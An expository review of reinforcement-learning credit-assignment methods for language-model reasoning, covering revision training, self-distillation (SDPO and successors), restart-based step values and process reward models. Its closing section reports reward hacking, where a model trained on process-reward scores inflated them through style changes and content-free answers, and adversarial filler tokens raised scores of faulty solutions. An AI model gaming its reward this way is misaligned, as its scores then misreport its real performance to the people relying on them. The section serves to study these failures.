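Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.4% on six mathematics tests with ReflectRL and 37.0% with GRPO. More than half of the difference comes from Minerva, where GRPO did unusually badly, and there was no gain on MATH-500. Bi and colleagues report that the average on three tests outside mathematics rose from 20.9% to 40.0%, which they attribute to more general reasoning. Most of that gain came from ARC, where the score rose from 22.5% to 65.4%. Guessing among the usual four options would score about 25%, yet another of their models scored 0.4% on ARC before training. A score that far below chance suggests answers in the wrong format, so much of the improvement may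 come from better formatting.

Bi and colleagues find that the benefit depends heavily on which model wrote the wrong solutions. Those from DeepSeek-R1 made the trained model much more likely to succeed, while the trained model's own helped only a little and those from a weaker model did harm. R1's solutions stayed sound for longer before going wrong, according to a model that scores each step. Removing either the sound opening or the error reduced the benefit. ReflectRL is therefore partly a way of learning from a stronger model, and it provides little evidence about how much a model can learn from its own mistakes.

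The checking program may have counted some correct solutions as failures, for instance because of their format, and the model would then have been learning from correct work. One of the paper's examples asks which number, divided by 20, gives a quotient of 10 and a remainder of 10. DeepSeek-R1 could very likely work out that the answer is 210.

### Does practice at revising improve first attempts?

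There are reasons to expect some improvement. The same parameters produce first attempts and revisions, so a better grasp of a topic should help with both. If the model ignores the old solution, practice at revising is simply more practice at solving. But if it learns to rely on the old solution, it learns something it can't use on a first attempt. These are the percentages of first attempts that were right, with each method compared with training that had no revision:

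| Source | Test | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | MATH | 61.8 | 60.0 |
| Ren and colleagues | Six mathematics tests | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | LiveCodeBench | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Bi and colleagues | Six mathematics tests | 37.0 | 42.4 |
| Liufu and colleagues | Bug fixing | 38.9 | 41.7 |

The largest gain comes from the method that uses a stronger model's work. Among the others, CIPO has the best result, though its ablations raise doubts about it. For SCoRe and REVES, first attempts stayed about the same or got slightly worse. In an ablation of REVES on AIME 2025, adding only revision prompts lowered the score for first answers from 10.4% to 7.9%, but raised the score with up to four answers from 13.4% to 16.5%.

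An experiment with an image generator more cleanly separates revising an answer from producing a good first one. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to inspect and correct its own pictures, but excluded the first picture from the reinforcement-learning update. On a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, the final score rose from 72% to 84%, while the score for first pictures stayed between 70% and 73%, with no statistically significant change. Training the same model directly on first pictures raised that score from 71% to 76%. Learning to revise may improve first attempts more in language models, because solving a problem and correcting a solution are more alike than drawing a picture and describing its flaws.

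Liufu and colleagues ran the most useful control for language models. Their method gives the agent both extra attempts and information about its failures, and either could improve first attempts. To separate the two, they trained another version that got a second try after each failure but saw only the original task. Its first attempts succeeded 40.4% of the time, compared with 38.9% for GRPO and 41.7% for the full method, so about half of the improvement came without any revision. The remaining 1.3 points could easily be chance, since each version was trained only once and tested on 500 tasks.

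## Using hindsight to score each token of a failed attempt

Revision requires a second attempt, and even a successful revision doesn't show which part of the first attempt was wrong. Another method uses less compute. The model rereads its failed attempt with added information, such as an error message, and computes the probability of each token again. If a token is now much less likely than it was when the model wrote it, the attempt probably went wrong there.

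*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) builds on this idea with a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation usually trains a student model to match the next-token probabilities of a stronger teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, and the teacher, called the self-teacher, has only one advantage, which is extra text in its prompt.

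### How SDPO assigns credit

1. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem. The verifier returns feedback $f$ on each, such as an error message and the input that caused it.
2. For each attempt, the software writes a second prompt. It contains the problem, a correct solution from the same group if there is one, the feedback on the attempt if it failed, and an instruction to solve the problem correctly.
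3. The software places the original attempt after this prompt, as if the model were writing it now, and the model computes the probability of every token again.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the extra text towards its probabilities with it.

The loss for an attempt $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

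The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The algorithm treats the second distribution as fixed during the update, because otherwise the self-teacher could reduce the loss by ignoring the feedback. The gradient has the same form as a policy gradient, with a separate advantage for every token $v$ that could have come next:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

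Step 3 adds little computation, since the model can score all the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

One of the paper's examples asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's answer uses `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With invented probabilities, the credits might look like this:

| Token | Probability before feedback | After feedback | Credit |
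|---|---|---|---|
| `range(1,` | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| `n` | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.89 |
| `1` | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| `)` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

SDPO puts almost all of the penalty on the plus sign. The `1` after it keeps a high probability because it is still the natural continuation of `n +`. GRPO would give all five tokens the same penalty. SDPO also scores tokens that the model didn't write. If the probability of a closing bracket right after `n` rises from 0.08 to 0.93, the bracket gets a credit of +2.45. Unlike an ordinary penalty, the update therefore teaches the model what to write instead of the mistake.

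In an ideal case the credit has an exact meaning. Suppose the extra information were only that the attempt will succeed, and the model adjusted its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Then

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)} = \log \frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_t)}$$

where $V$ is again the chance of reaching a right answer from a given point. In the earlier example, a useful substitution raised that chance from 22.5% to 40%. It would get a credit of +0.58 every time, including in the 60% of cases where the attempt later failed. A real model only approximates Bayes' rule, and a real prompt contains an error message or one particular solution. The credits are therefore biased, as Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge, but they should be much less noisy than a single mark for the whole attempt.

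Two changes keep training stable. First, the self-teacher's parameters follow the student's slowly. In programming, the best accuracy was 36.1% when the self-teacher was always the current model, 48.8% when it stayed frozen, and 49.3% to 50.6% when it changed slowly. Second, the experiments use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, which limits the penalty on any one token to 0.35. In the example above, the plus sign would get −0.32 and the bracket +0.92.

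### When the only feedback is "wrong"

When the verifier returns only a mark, SDPO relies on a successful attempt from the same group, which it includes in the second prompt as the correct solution. The model then scores each failed attempt with that solution in context. The model wrote the solution itself, so it adds no outside information.

If every attempt fails and there is no written feedback, the second prompt contains nothing useful, and SDPO has as little to learn from as GRPO. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes a variant called SD-Zero that needs only a right-or-wrong mark for each attempt. The model revises its attempt after seeing the mark, and SD-Zero trains it on the result.

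To test SDPO without written feedback, Hübotter and colleagues used undergraduate science questions and a task that requires choosing the right software tool. These are the best accuracies within five hours of training, averaged over 16 attempts per question:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
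| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO leads by 3.3 points on average, but more than two-thirds of that lead comes from Olmo's chemistry score. Its lead averages about one point over the other nine comparisons. But SDPO often learned faster, and its answers were less than a third as long on average.

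### Learning from error messages

The main test with written feedback used 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, which needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. Hübotter and colleagues note that 48.8% is better than Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5%. But SDPO trained Qwen3-8B on the same 131 problems, using half of the test cases, so the comparison with Claude is weak evidence of general programming ability.

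Another experiment varied what the self-teacher saw:

| Extra information | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Test output alone produced most of the improvement, and it is available even when every attempt fails. Putting the failed attempt into the prompt made results worse, because the self-teacher then tended to repeat it. The bug-fixing agents in the previous section had a similar problem when they were given only their failed patch.

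Token-level credit explains only part of SDPO's lead over GRPO. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the credits over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same value, SDPO did worse but still clearly beat GRPO. The feedback evidently helps even when it isn't used to locate the error.

The most relevant test for groups in which every attempt failed used nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts. SDPO worked on one problem at a time and updated the model after every 16 attempts, using the feedback on its failures. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation that included past feedback. The difference between SDPO and independent attempts is equivalent to about one of the nine problems.

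### How well must the model use the feedback?

SDPO depends on the model's ability to work out what the feedback implies for its attempt. On LiveCodeBench, it beat GRPO by a wide margin with the larger Qwen3 models but only slightly with the smaller ones. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates improved results for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, but slightly worsened them for Qwen3-8B.

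The self-teacher only has to shift probability in a useful direction, even if it can't solve the problem itself. For example, an error message about division by zero can make a faulty line less likely without revealing the right algorithm. Repeated small shifts can eventually lead to a solution. On most of the hard problems in the single-problem test, the self-teacher's accuracy was exactly zero at the start.

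Models also differ in how they respond to feedback, so later methods change what the self-teacher sees, and sometimes which text it scores:

| Method | Extra information | Text that training changes | Can it learn when all first attempts fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Test output, a successful attempt | The attempt | Only with written feedback |
| RLTF-SD | A written critique | A second attempt | Only if a second attempt succeeds |
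| RESD | Reflections and stored lessons | The attempt | Yes |
| SRD | The attempt, the right answer and the type of error | A prediction of likely mistakes | Yes |
| SELF | The result of each action | The action and a prediction of its result | Yes |

### Written critiques

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt a problem, read a judge's critique and try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts improved the second but did little for the first. Their method, RLTF-SD, therefore trains the model to produce the second attempt from the original problem alone, without the critique.

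RLTF-SD uses the average score of the first attempts as the baseline for the second attempts. Suppose all eight first attempts fail and all eight second attempts succeed. Each second attempt then gets an advantage of +1. If the baseline were the average score of the second attempts, every advantage would be zero, even though the critiques worked.

The second attempts are off-policy data, because the model wrote them with a critique in its context. Correcting for this with probability ratios made training so noisy that Song and colleagues got better results without the correction. RLTF-SD also gives every token of the second attempt the same credit, so it uses the critique to find a better answer but not to locate the error. A companion method trains the model to predict the critique. Both methods did better than GRPO on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

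### Reflections when successes are rare

SDPO performs much worse with only one attempt per problem, because there is then no successful attempt to show the self-teacher. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* that raw feedback often shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. In their method, RESD, the model writes a reflection on why the attempt failed, then adds any reusable lesson to a shared list called the playbook. The software removes entries that mislead later attempts more often than they help. The self-teacher sees the reflection and the playbook, but the student doesn't.

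These are the percentages of test problems solved per attempt:

| Task | Before training | SDPO | RESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching programs in an unfamiliar language | 0.4 | 1.0 | 35.8 |
| Simulating bouncing objects, easy | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Simulating bouncing objects, medium | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Labelling items in financial reports | 39.3 | 40.9 | 53.7 |

The first task shows how the lessons build up. One program had to accept any sequence of colours that contained a given pattern. The first version referred to a state that didn't exist. The second rejected sequences that began with some other colour, and the third fixed that but looped forever when the input ran out. The fourth was correct. After each failure, the model recorded a rule about the language or the situation.

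These rules apply to every problem in the task, which helps explain the large gain. Mistakes in competition mathematics are more varied, so a playbook might help less there. RESD improved faster than GRPO at first, even though GRPO made eight attempts per problem at each step. RESD's accuracy later declined on the easy simulation task, and the paper suggests switching to GRPO once successes become common.

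### Predicting mistakes before they happen

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (SRD; Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also learns from failed attempts, but it scores the tokens of a prediction instead of those of the attempt. The model sees only the problem and predicts which mistakes it might make. The self-teacher scores each token of this prediction after seeing a failed attempt, the right answer and a label that marks the attempt as wrong, badly formatted or too long. SRD then adds a loss term to GRPO's, with a weight of 0.01, that brings the student's probabilities closer to the self-teacher's.

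One of the paper's examples is a group of eight failures by Qwen3.5-2B. The task is to count the ways to replace the question marks in a string of As, Bs and question marks so that no stretch of $K$ characters reads the same backwards. Four attempts reached the token limit without running any code, and a fifth reached it after one failed run. The other three kept running code until they had used all eight turns.

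The program in the longest attempt returned zero for every sample and had three bugs: it kept the whole growing string instead of the last few characters, stored results in the wrong position, and never used the input string. Before the attempts, the model's prediction was only a general warning against confusing brute force with dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from smaller cases. The lessons drawn afterwards were more specific: preserve the fixed characters, treat short strings as valid, and check each newly completed stretch. They concern the right part of the program, and the first comes close to identifying the third bug, but none identifies a bug exactly.

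Performance improved greatly even with such imprecise lessons. In a run on programming problems with this model, 98% of groups gave GRPO no signal, and the model's success rate on training problems peaked at 1.6% before falling to zero. With SRD, it reached 60.6%. This may be partly because many failures came from general habits, such as reasoning up to the token limit without running any code. A warning learned on one problem would then help on others, and GRPO could take over once some attempts succeeded. SRD also had an advantage over GRPO because its self-teacher was given the right answers.

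SRD helped larger models too. With Qwen3.5-4B, adding it to GRPO raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 46.2% to 56.3%. Adding lessons from successful attempts did not consistently raise scores further.

### The consequences of an agent's actions

An agent that uses tools gets feedback after every action, so a self-teacher can score each action in light of what happened next. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, found that this alone helped little. Their method, SELF, also trains the model to predict the result of each action. On a test of customer-service conversations, these are the percentages of tasks solved in at least one of four attempts:

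| Model | Before training | SDPO | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 27.2 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 | 36.8 | 39.1 | 43.2 |

The prediction task seems to work by making the self-teacher better at using feedback. For the smaller model, the self-teacher's success rate was 30.1% without prediction training and 46.7% with it. Prediction training without self-distillation lowered the agent's success rate to 20.1%, so being able to predict what an action will do isn't enough to choose a good one.

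Extra information can also lower a model's score. When Guo and colleagues added the true outcome and other reference information to the input of SDPO's self-teacher, the smaller model's score fell from 30.4% to 22.5%.

### Why self-distillation can damage reasoning

SDPO's credits measure how much less likely a token becomes once the model is given more information, but a token that becomes less likely isn't always a mistake. Suppose a model checking its work has a 30% chance of writing "Wait" at a particular point, and only a 2% chance when it is given the solution. The word gets a credit of −2.71, almost as low as the faulty plus sign in the earlier example. The probability falls because the solution makes checking unnecessary, but the model may still need to check its work when it doesn't have the solution.

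In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems and counted how often its answers used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 183 of these words without help, but only 1,873 tokens and nine of these words when the prompt included a full solution.

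Next they fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct unaided answers or 800 correct guided ones. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the unaided answers and to 20.2% with the guided ones. The guided answers were also much shorter, so this comparison can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of showing less working.

The main experiment compared SDPO with GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems. GRPO raised the same model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO lowered it by about 40%. SDPO still lowered the score, but by less, when the self-teacher was given only the final write-up of a solution and not the reasoning that led to it. With Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, GRPO quickly made the model's answers longer and improved its results on the training problems. SDPO made the answers shorter, and the AIME score fell from 25% to 23%.

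To test the cause, Kim and colleagues trained with GRPO but penalised the ten words wherever they occurred, even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and less accurate, though SDPO did more damage. This supports their explanation, but a run that penalised ten other common words would make the case stronger, because penalising any frequent words in correct answers might do some harm.

Kim and colleagues attribute SDPO's earlier successes to the narrow range of its training problems. The chemistry questions come in only six main types, and the programming experiment trained and tested on the same 131 problems. When they trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO also learned quickly and gave answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. Even when trained on the full set, it scored below the untrained model on unseen tests.

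The objection applies most clearly to self-teachers that see a solution, since these experiments tested those. An error message reveals much less, so it may leave the self-teacher less certain.

Results from the SRD paper also point to a problem with showing the self-teacher a correct solution. After plain self-distillation with such a teacher, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 39.7% on mathematics, compared with 55.1% after GRPO. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, self-distillation lowered the model's score from 67.9% to 62.4%.

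### Attempts to fix it

One response is to show the self-teacher less information. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared showing it a full solution, the name of a strategy, a general framing of the problem, the problem's category, or only the answer. The best choice depended on the model's size and the task.

In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation discourages students from reconsidering and teaches them to cite a reference solution they can't see. They still gave the solution to the self-teacher, but during training they shifted the self-teacher's hidden states in one direction that suppresses such citations and another that encourages reconsideration. Both behaviours returned to the untrained model's levels, and accuracy on competition mathematics was higher than with ordinary self-distillation.

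In another approach, the verifier's result determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher determines only how strongly each token counts. Training then can't make "Wait" less likely in a correct answer just because the self-teacher wouldn't have written it. Cui and colleagues describe this method, RLSD, along with SRPO, which uses ordinary reinforcement learning for correct attempts and self-distillation for failed ones. In the SRD paper's mathematics comparison, RLSD avoided most of the damage but had no clear advantage over GRPO. It averaged 47.2% with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 46.2% for GRPO, and 52.8% with the 9-billion one, compared with 55.1%.

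One result raises doubts about what the credits measure. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) replaced the solution in the self-teacher's prompt with a worked solution to a different problem, and self-distillation still improved the model. Such a prompt can't reveal where the attempt went wrong, so at least some of the benefit must come from a general change in how the model writes after reading a worked solution. Error messages may still help to locate mistakes, as they seem to in the simplest examples. Comparing the lowest-scoring tokens with errors that people have marked would test this directly.

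## Estimating how much each reasoning step contributed

To estimate how promising a failed attempt was at some point, the software can cut it off there and have the model finish it several times. If half of the endings generated from just before a step succeed, but hardly any generated from just after it do, that step probably caused the failure. This method needs a verifier but no written feedback. It also measures what a step led to, whereas self-distillation infers this from changes in token probabilities. But generating the endings takes a lot of computation, so most methods restart from only a few points or train a model to predict the results.

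### The value of a partial solution

The value of a partial solution is the model's chance of reaching a right answer from there, and a step's credit is the change in value that it causes. Suppose a model has to find the larger of two numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91 (the answer is 13), and that it succeeds 40% of the time. With invented values, a failed attempt might look like this:

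| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Change in chance | Final result minus chance before the step | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numbers $x$ and $20 - x$ | 45% | +5 | −40 | −40 |
| 2. Write $x(20 - x) = 91$ | 60% | +15 | −45 | −40 |
| 3. Rearrange to $x^2 - 20x - 91 = 0$ | 10% | −50 | −60 | −40 |
| 4. Solve to get 23.8 or −3.8 | 5% | −5 | −10 | −40 |
| 5. Answer 23.8 | 0% | −5 | −5 | −40 |

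Step 3 has a sign error. Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success puts nearly all the blame on that step and gives the first two steps positive credit, even though the attempt failed. These changes add up to the final result minus the initial chance, or −40 points. Uniform credit gives the full −40 points to every step.

The fourth column compares the attempt's result with the chance of success before each step. Shen and colleagues explain that PPO's usual advantage formula has a parameter for blending this estimate with the third column's. If the values are exact, both estimates are right on average. But the fourth column is noisier because it also depends on everything the model wrote later. It also never gives positive credit to a step in a failed attempt.

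A step's credit doesn't always match its correctness. Step 4 solves its equation correctly, but it loses five points because the model missed a chance to correct the sign error. A sound step can also lose value if it starts a method the model can't finish, and a mistake doesn't lower the value if the model always corrects it. The values change as the model improves, so old estimates go out of date.

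### Restarting from every step

The direct way to estimate the value of a partial solution is to have the model continue it several times and count how many continuations succeed. VinePPO (2024) did this at the boundaries between steps, replacing the critic that PPO trains. The paper reported that critics were barely better than chance at picking the best of several alternative steps. VinePPO did better than PPO on GSM8K and MATH.

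Attempts at those problems are short. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives typical lengths of 3 to 10 steps for GSM8K, 5 to 20 for MATH, and 20 to 100 for competition problems such as AIME. With eight restarts per step, a five-step attempt needs 40 continuations and a 100-step attempt needs 800. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so those 800 contain about as much text as 400 full attempts.

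Even then, the estimates are rough. If the true chance of success is 10%, eight restarts give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{8}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points, and all eight fail 43% of the time. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 15 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 72 restarts per step, or 7,200 continuations for one attempt.

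Whether restarting from each step is worthwhile depends on what the model needs to learn. At a 10% success rate, eight restarts per step reduce the variance of each step's credit to about a quarter of its value under uniform credit. The same computation could generate 400 more attempts, which would reduce the noise far more for habits that recur across problems but would provide little information about a mistake that matters in only one problem.

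Restarting from fewer points takes less compute. Segment Policy Optimization (SPO) divides an attempt into longer segments and estimates a value only at their boundaries. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model picks one segment that seems decisive, and the agent restarts only from its two ends. With eight restarts at each end, that would take 16 continuations.

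According to Zhang, comparing restarts measures the true effect of a step only when both sets of continuations begin from the same state and use the same model, length limit and verifier. Text generation nearly meets these conditions, but the software can compute slightly different probabilities when it reprocesses a text than when it first generated it. Zhang recommends measuring this noise by repeating restarts that should be identical.

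### Cutting off an attempt at its first fatal step

Restarts can also show where a failed attempt went wrong. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained smaller models on new math problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each wrong attempt by a smaller model, they looked for the "first pit", the earliest step after which continuations led to wrong answers on average. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer a correct solution over the failed attempt cut off after that step.

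Ordinary DPO, which used whole wrong attempts, improved little as the number of problems grew. Cutting the attempts off at the first pit worked as well as having eight times as much synthetic data, while adding the smaller model's own correct solutions worked as well as having twice as much.

The eightfold figure makes the improvement sound larger than it is. In the curves that Setlur and colleagues fitted, the error rate falls slowly as the number of problems $D$ grows, in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. Eight times the data would therefore cut errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold figure also counts only training problems and leaves out the computation needed to find the pits.

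This method assigns credit only partially. It leaves out everything after the fatal step, but the rejected text still includes the sound steps before it. Those steps are penalized except to the extent that the correct solution contains similar ones.

### Restarting where the model thinks it went wrong

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, restart from a single point and let the model choose it. Their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), uses the same number of attempts per problem as GRPO with groups of eight:

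1. The model attempts a problem, ending each reasoning step with a marker. The software sets aside the first attempt that fails and collects four others.
2. The software shows the model its failed attempt with the steps numbered, tells it that the final answer is wrong, and asks which step first went wrong.
3. The software deletes that step and everything after it. The model writes four continuations from the remaining text.
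4. The verifier marks the four attempts and the four continuations. GRPO computes advantages within each group of four, and the update leaves out the opening that the continuations share.

If one of the four continuations succeeds, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. These advantages apply only to the text after the restart, so restarting before step 3 in the example above would leave the first two steps unpenalised. SRPO doesn't estimate the value of every step, and all the text within a continuation still gets the same credit. It also never penalises the original failure, which it uses only as a starting point.

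Setting the first failure aside makes the other four attempts look too successful, although the paper says it keeps them independent. The procedure keeps any correct attempts that came before the failure while removing the failure itself. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 62% of the attempts left in the group will be correct.

#### Why choosing the restart point should help

Samanta and colleagues compare SRPO with a version that restarts from a random step, and use a theorem to explain why a chosen step should be better. They call a partial solution improvable if some next step would raise the expected reward by at least $\tau$ above the current average from there. Let $u$ be the share of the model's partial solutions that are improvable, and $H$ the number of steps. If rewards are at most 1, the theorem gives:

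| Restart points | Samples needed, in proportion to | Guaranteed improvement per update |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $1/(\tau^2 u^2)$ | $\tau^2 u^2 / (8H)$ |
| Only improvable ones | $1/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2 u / (16H)$ |

If 10% of partial solutions are improvable, restarting only from those requires a hundredth as many samples as restarting at random and guarantees five times as much improvement. Most random restarts begin where there is little to gain, which scales the signal by the improvable fraction $u$ without reducing the noise, so the number of samples needed grows as $1/u^2$. When more than half of partial solutions are improvable, however, restarting only from those guarantees less improvement than restarting at random.

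The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires an oracle that always recognises an improvable partial solution, a finite set of possible next steps that the algorithm tries at random, and a finite family of value functions that includes the true one. It also covers only a single update. In practice, a language model can write an enormous number of different next steps, and it often misidentifies where it went wrong. So the theorem supports choosing restart points carefully, but it can't be used to predict how much SRPO will gain.

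#### Results against GRPO

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. SRPO had the best score on seven sets with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on six with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. These are averages over three runs for five of the sets:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Random restarts | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
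| Qwen, olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, strategy questions | 71.4 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen, common sense | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, strategy questions | 55.0 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| OLMo, common sense | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
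| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

With Qwen, none of these methods improved results on the kind of problem used for training. The large gains came on other subjects, which is surprising for a method meant to find errors in mathematical reasoning. Samanta and colleagues regard these gains as generalisation, but they could also reflect a change in how the model answers such questions, for instance in how reliably it follows the required format.

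The benefit of choosing the restart point is also uncertain. With Qwen, random restarts produced about 70% to 80% of SRPO's gain over GRPO on common sense, materials science and physics. With OLMo, they did worse than GRPO on the same three subjects, but the standard deviations between runs were 12 to 26 points. SRPO's results with OLMo varied much less, which may be its clearest advantage.

The programming results are more direct evidence. OLMo trained on 383 LiveCodeBench problems, with some test cases held back for evaluation. SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and matched GRPO's scores two to three times as fast, while random restarts did about as well as GRPO. However, SRPO took 1.5 times as long to train, because the continuations can't start until the model has failed and chosen a restart point. If the speed-up is measured in updates, SRPO was only 1.3 to 2 times as fast in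 hours.

#### How well the model finds its own mistakes

In the programming runs, attempts averaged about 17 steps. Samanta and colleagues compared SRPO's restart points with the first error that Claude Opus 4.5 identified in each attempt. About half of the restarts came at or before the error, and the rest came after it, so the text kept from the original attempt still contained the mistake. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the kept text was free of errors, and in 16.3% when it wasn't.

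They conclude that better error-finding would make SRPO more effective, which is plausible, but the comparison probably overstates the effect. A restart at the first step counts as error-free even though it is just a fresh attempt, and the model may find its mistakes more easily on problems it is better at solving.

A bigger limitation is that most restarts gave no signal because all four continuations had the same result, usually failure. This happened in 65% to 88% of restart groups, compared with 31% to 66% of groups of fresh attempts. Only 3.9% of continuations succeeded early in training, although this rose to 12.5% by the eleventh and last update. SRPO can therefore help with an all-failed group only if the model can finish the problem from a sound opening.

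### Predicting values instead of measuring them

Using a model to predict the value of each step avoids the computation that restarts require during training. Zhang considers restarts stronger evidence and treats learned critics, process reward models and language-model judges as proxies unless researchers have checked them against actual continuations.

PPO's critic is the oldest of these. *TPPO* (2026) tries to improve the critic without sampling extra continuations. Its critic outputs one number per token, and the running total gives the log-odds of success. In the example above, the sign error cuts the chance of success from 60% to 10%, so a perfect critic's outputs over that step would add up to −2.6. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes it as an open question whether methods that rely more on learned values can beat those that use measured outcomes.

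#### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each reasoning step. Early versions learned from steps that people had marked right or wrong. Zhang describes how Math-Shepherd automated this labeling by restarting from each step several times and marking the step correct if enough continuations reached the right answer. OmegaPRM reduced the number of restarts with a divide-and-conquer search, which halves the range of steps each time. If a 100-step attempt has a single fatal step, this search finds it with about seven restart points.

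Producing the training data then takes a fixed amount of compute, and scoring a new attempt takes little. But automatic labels are least informative on hard problems. If a model succeeds only 1% of the time from a sound partial solution, all eight restarts will fail 92% of the time, and the sound step will get the same label as a fatal one. More restarts or a stronger model to write the continuations would help, although with a stronger model the labels would reflect that model's chance of success instead of the learner's.

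Models can also learn to exploit the scores from process reward models. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems using only these scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of the answers were right. About 43% of the increase in scores came from changes in style.

The two families of reward model that Tiwari and colleagues tested failed in different ways. Skywork's models predict the chance of success, and training on their scores led to elaborate but faulty reasoning. Qwen's model looks for the first error, and training on its scores led to very short answers that avoided errors by including almost no content. When the researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions, the scores from Qwen's model mostly stayed high, so it had evidently learned little about whether a solution answers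 the question.

They also searched for meaningless text that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. Adding 100 tokens raised the average score that Skywork's smaller model gave from 0.24 to 0.95. With Skywork's larger model, the same method raised the score from 0.29 to 0.35 at best, and it failed against Qwen's model.

Ordinary RLVR wouldn't fail this badly, because the verifier would still reward right answers. But in a group where every attempt failed, any differences in reward would come from the process reward model alone. The AIME experiment is close to that case, because a model this small solves very few AIME problems.

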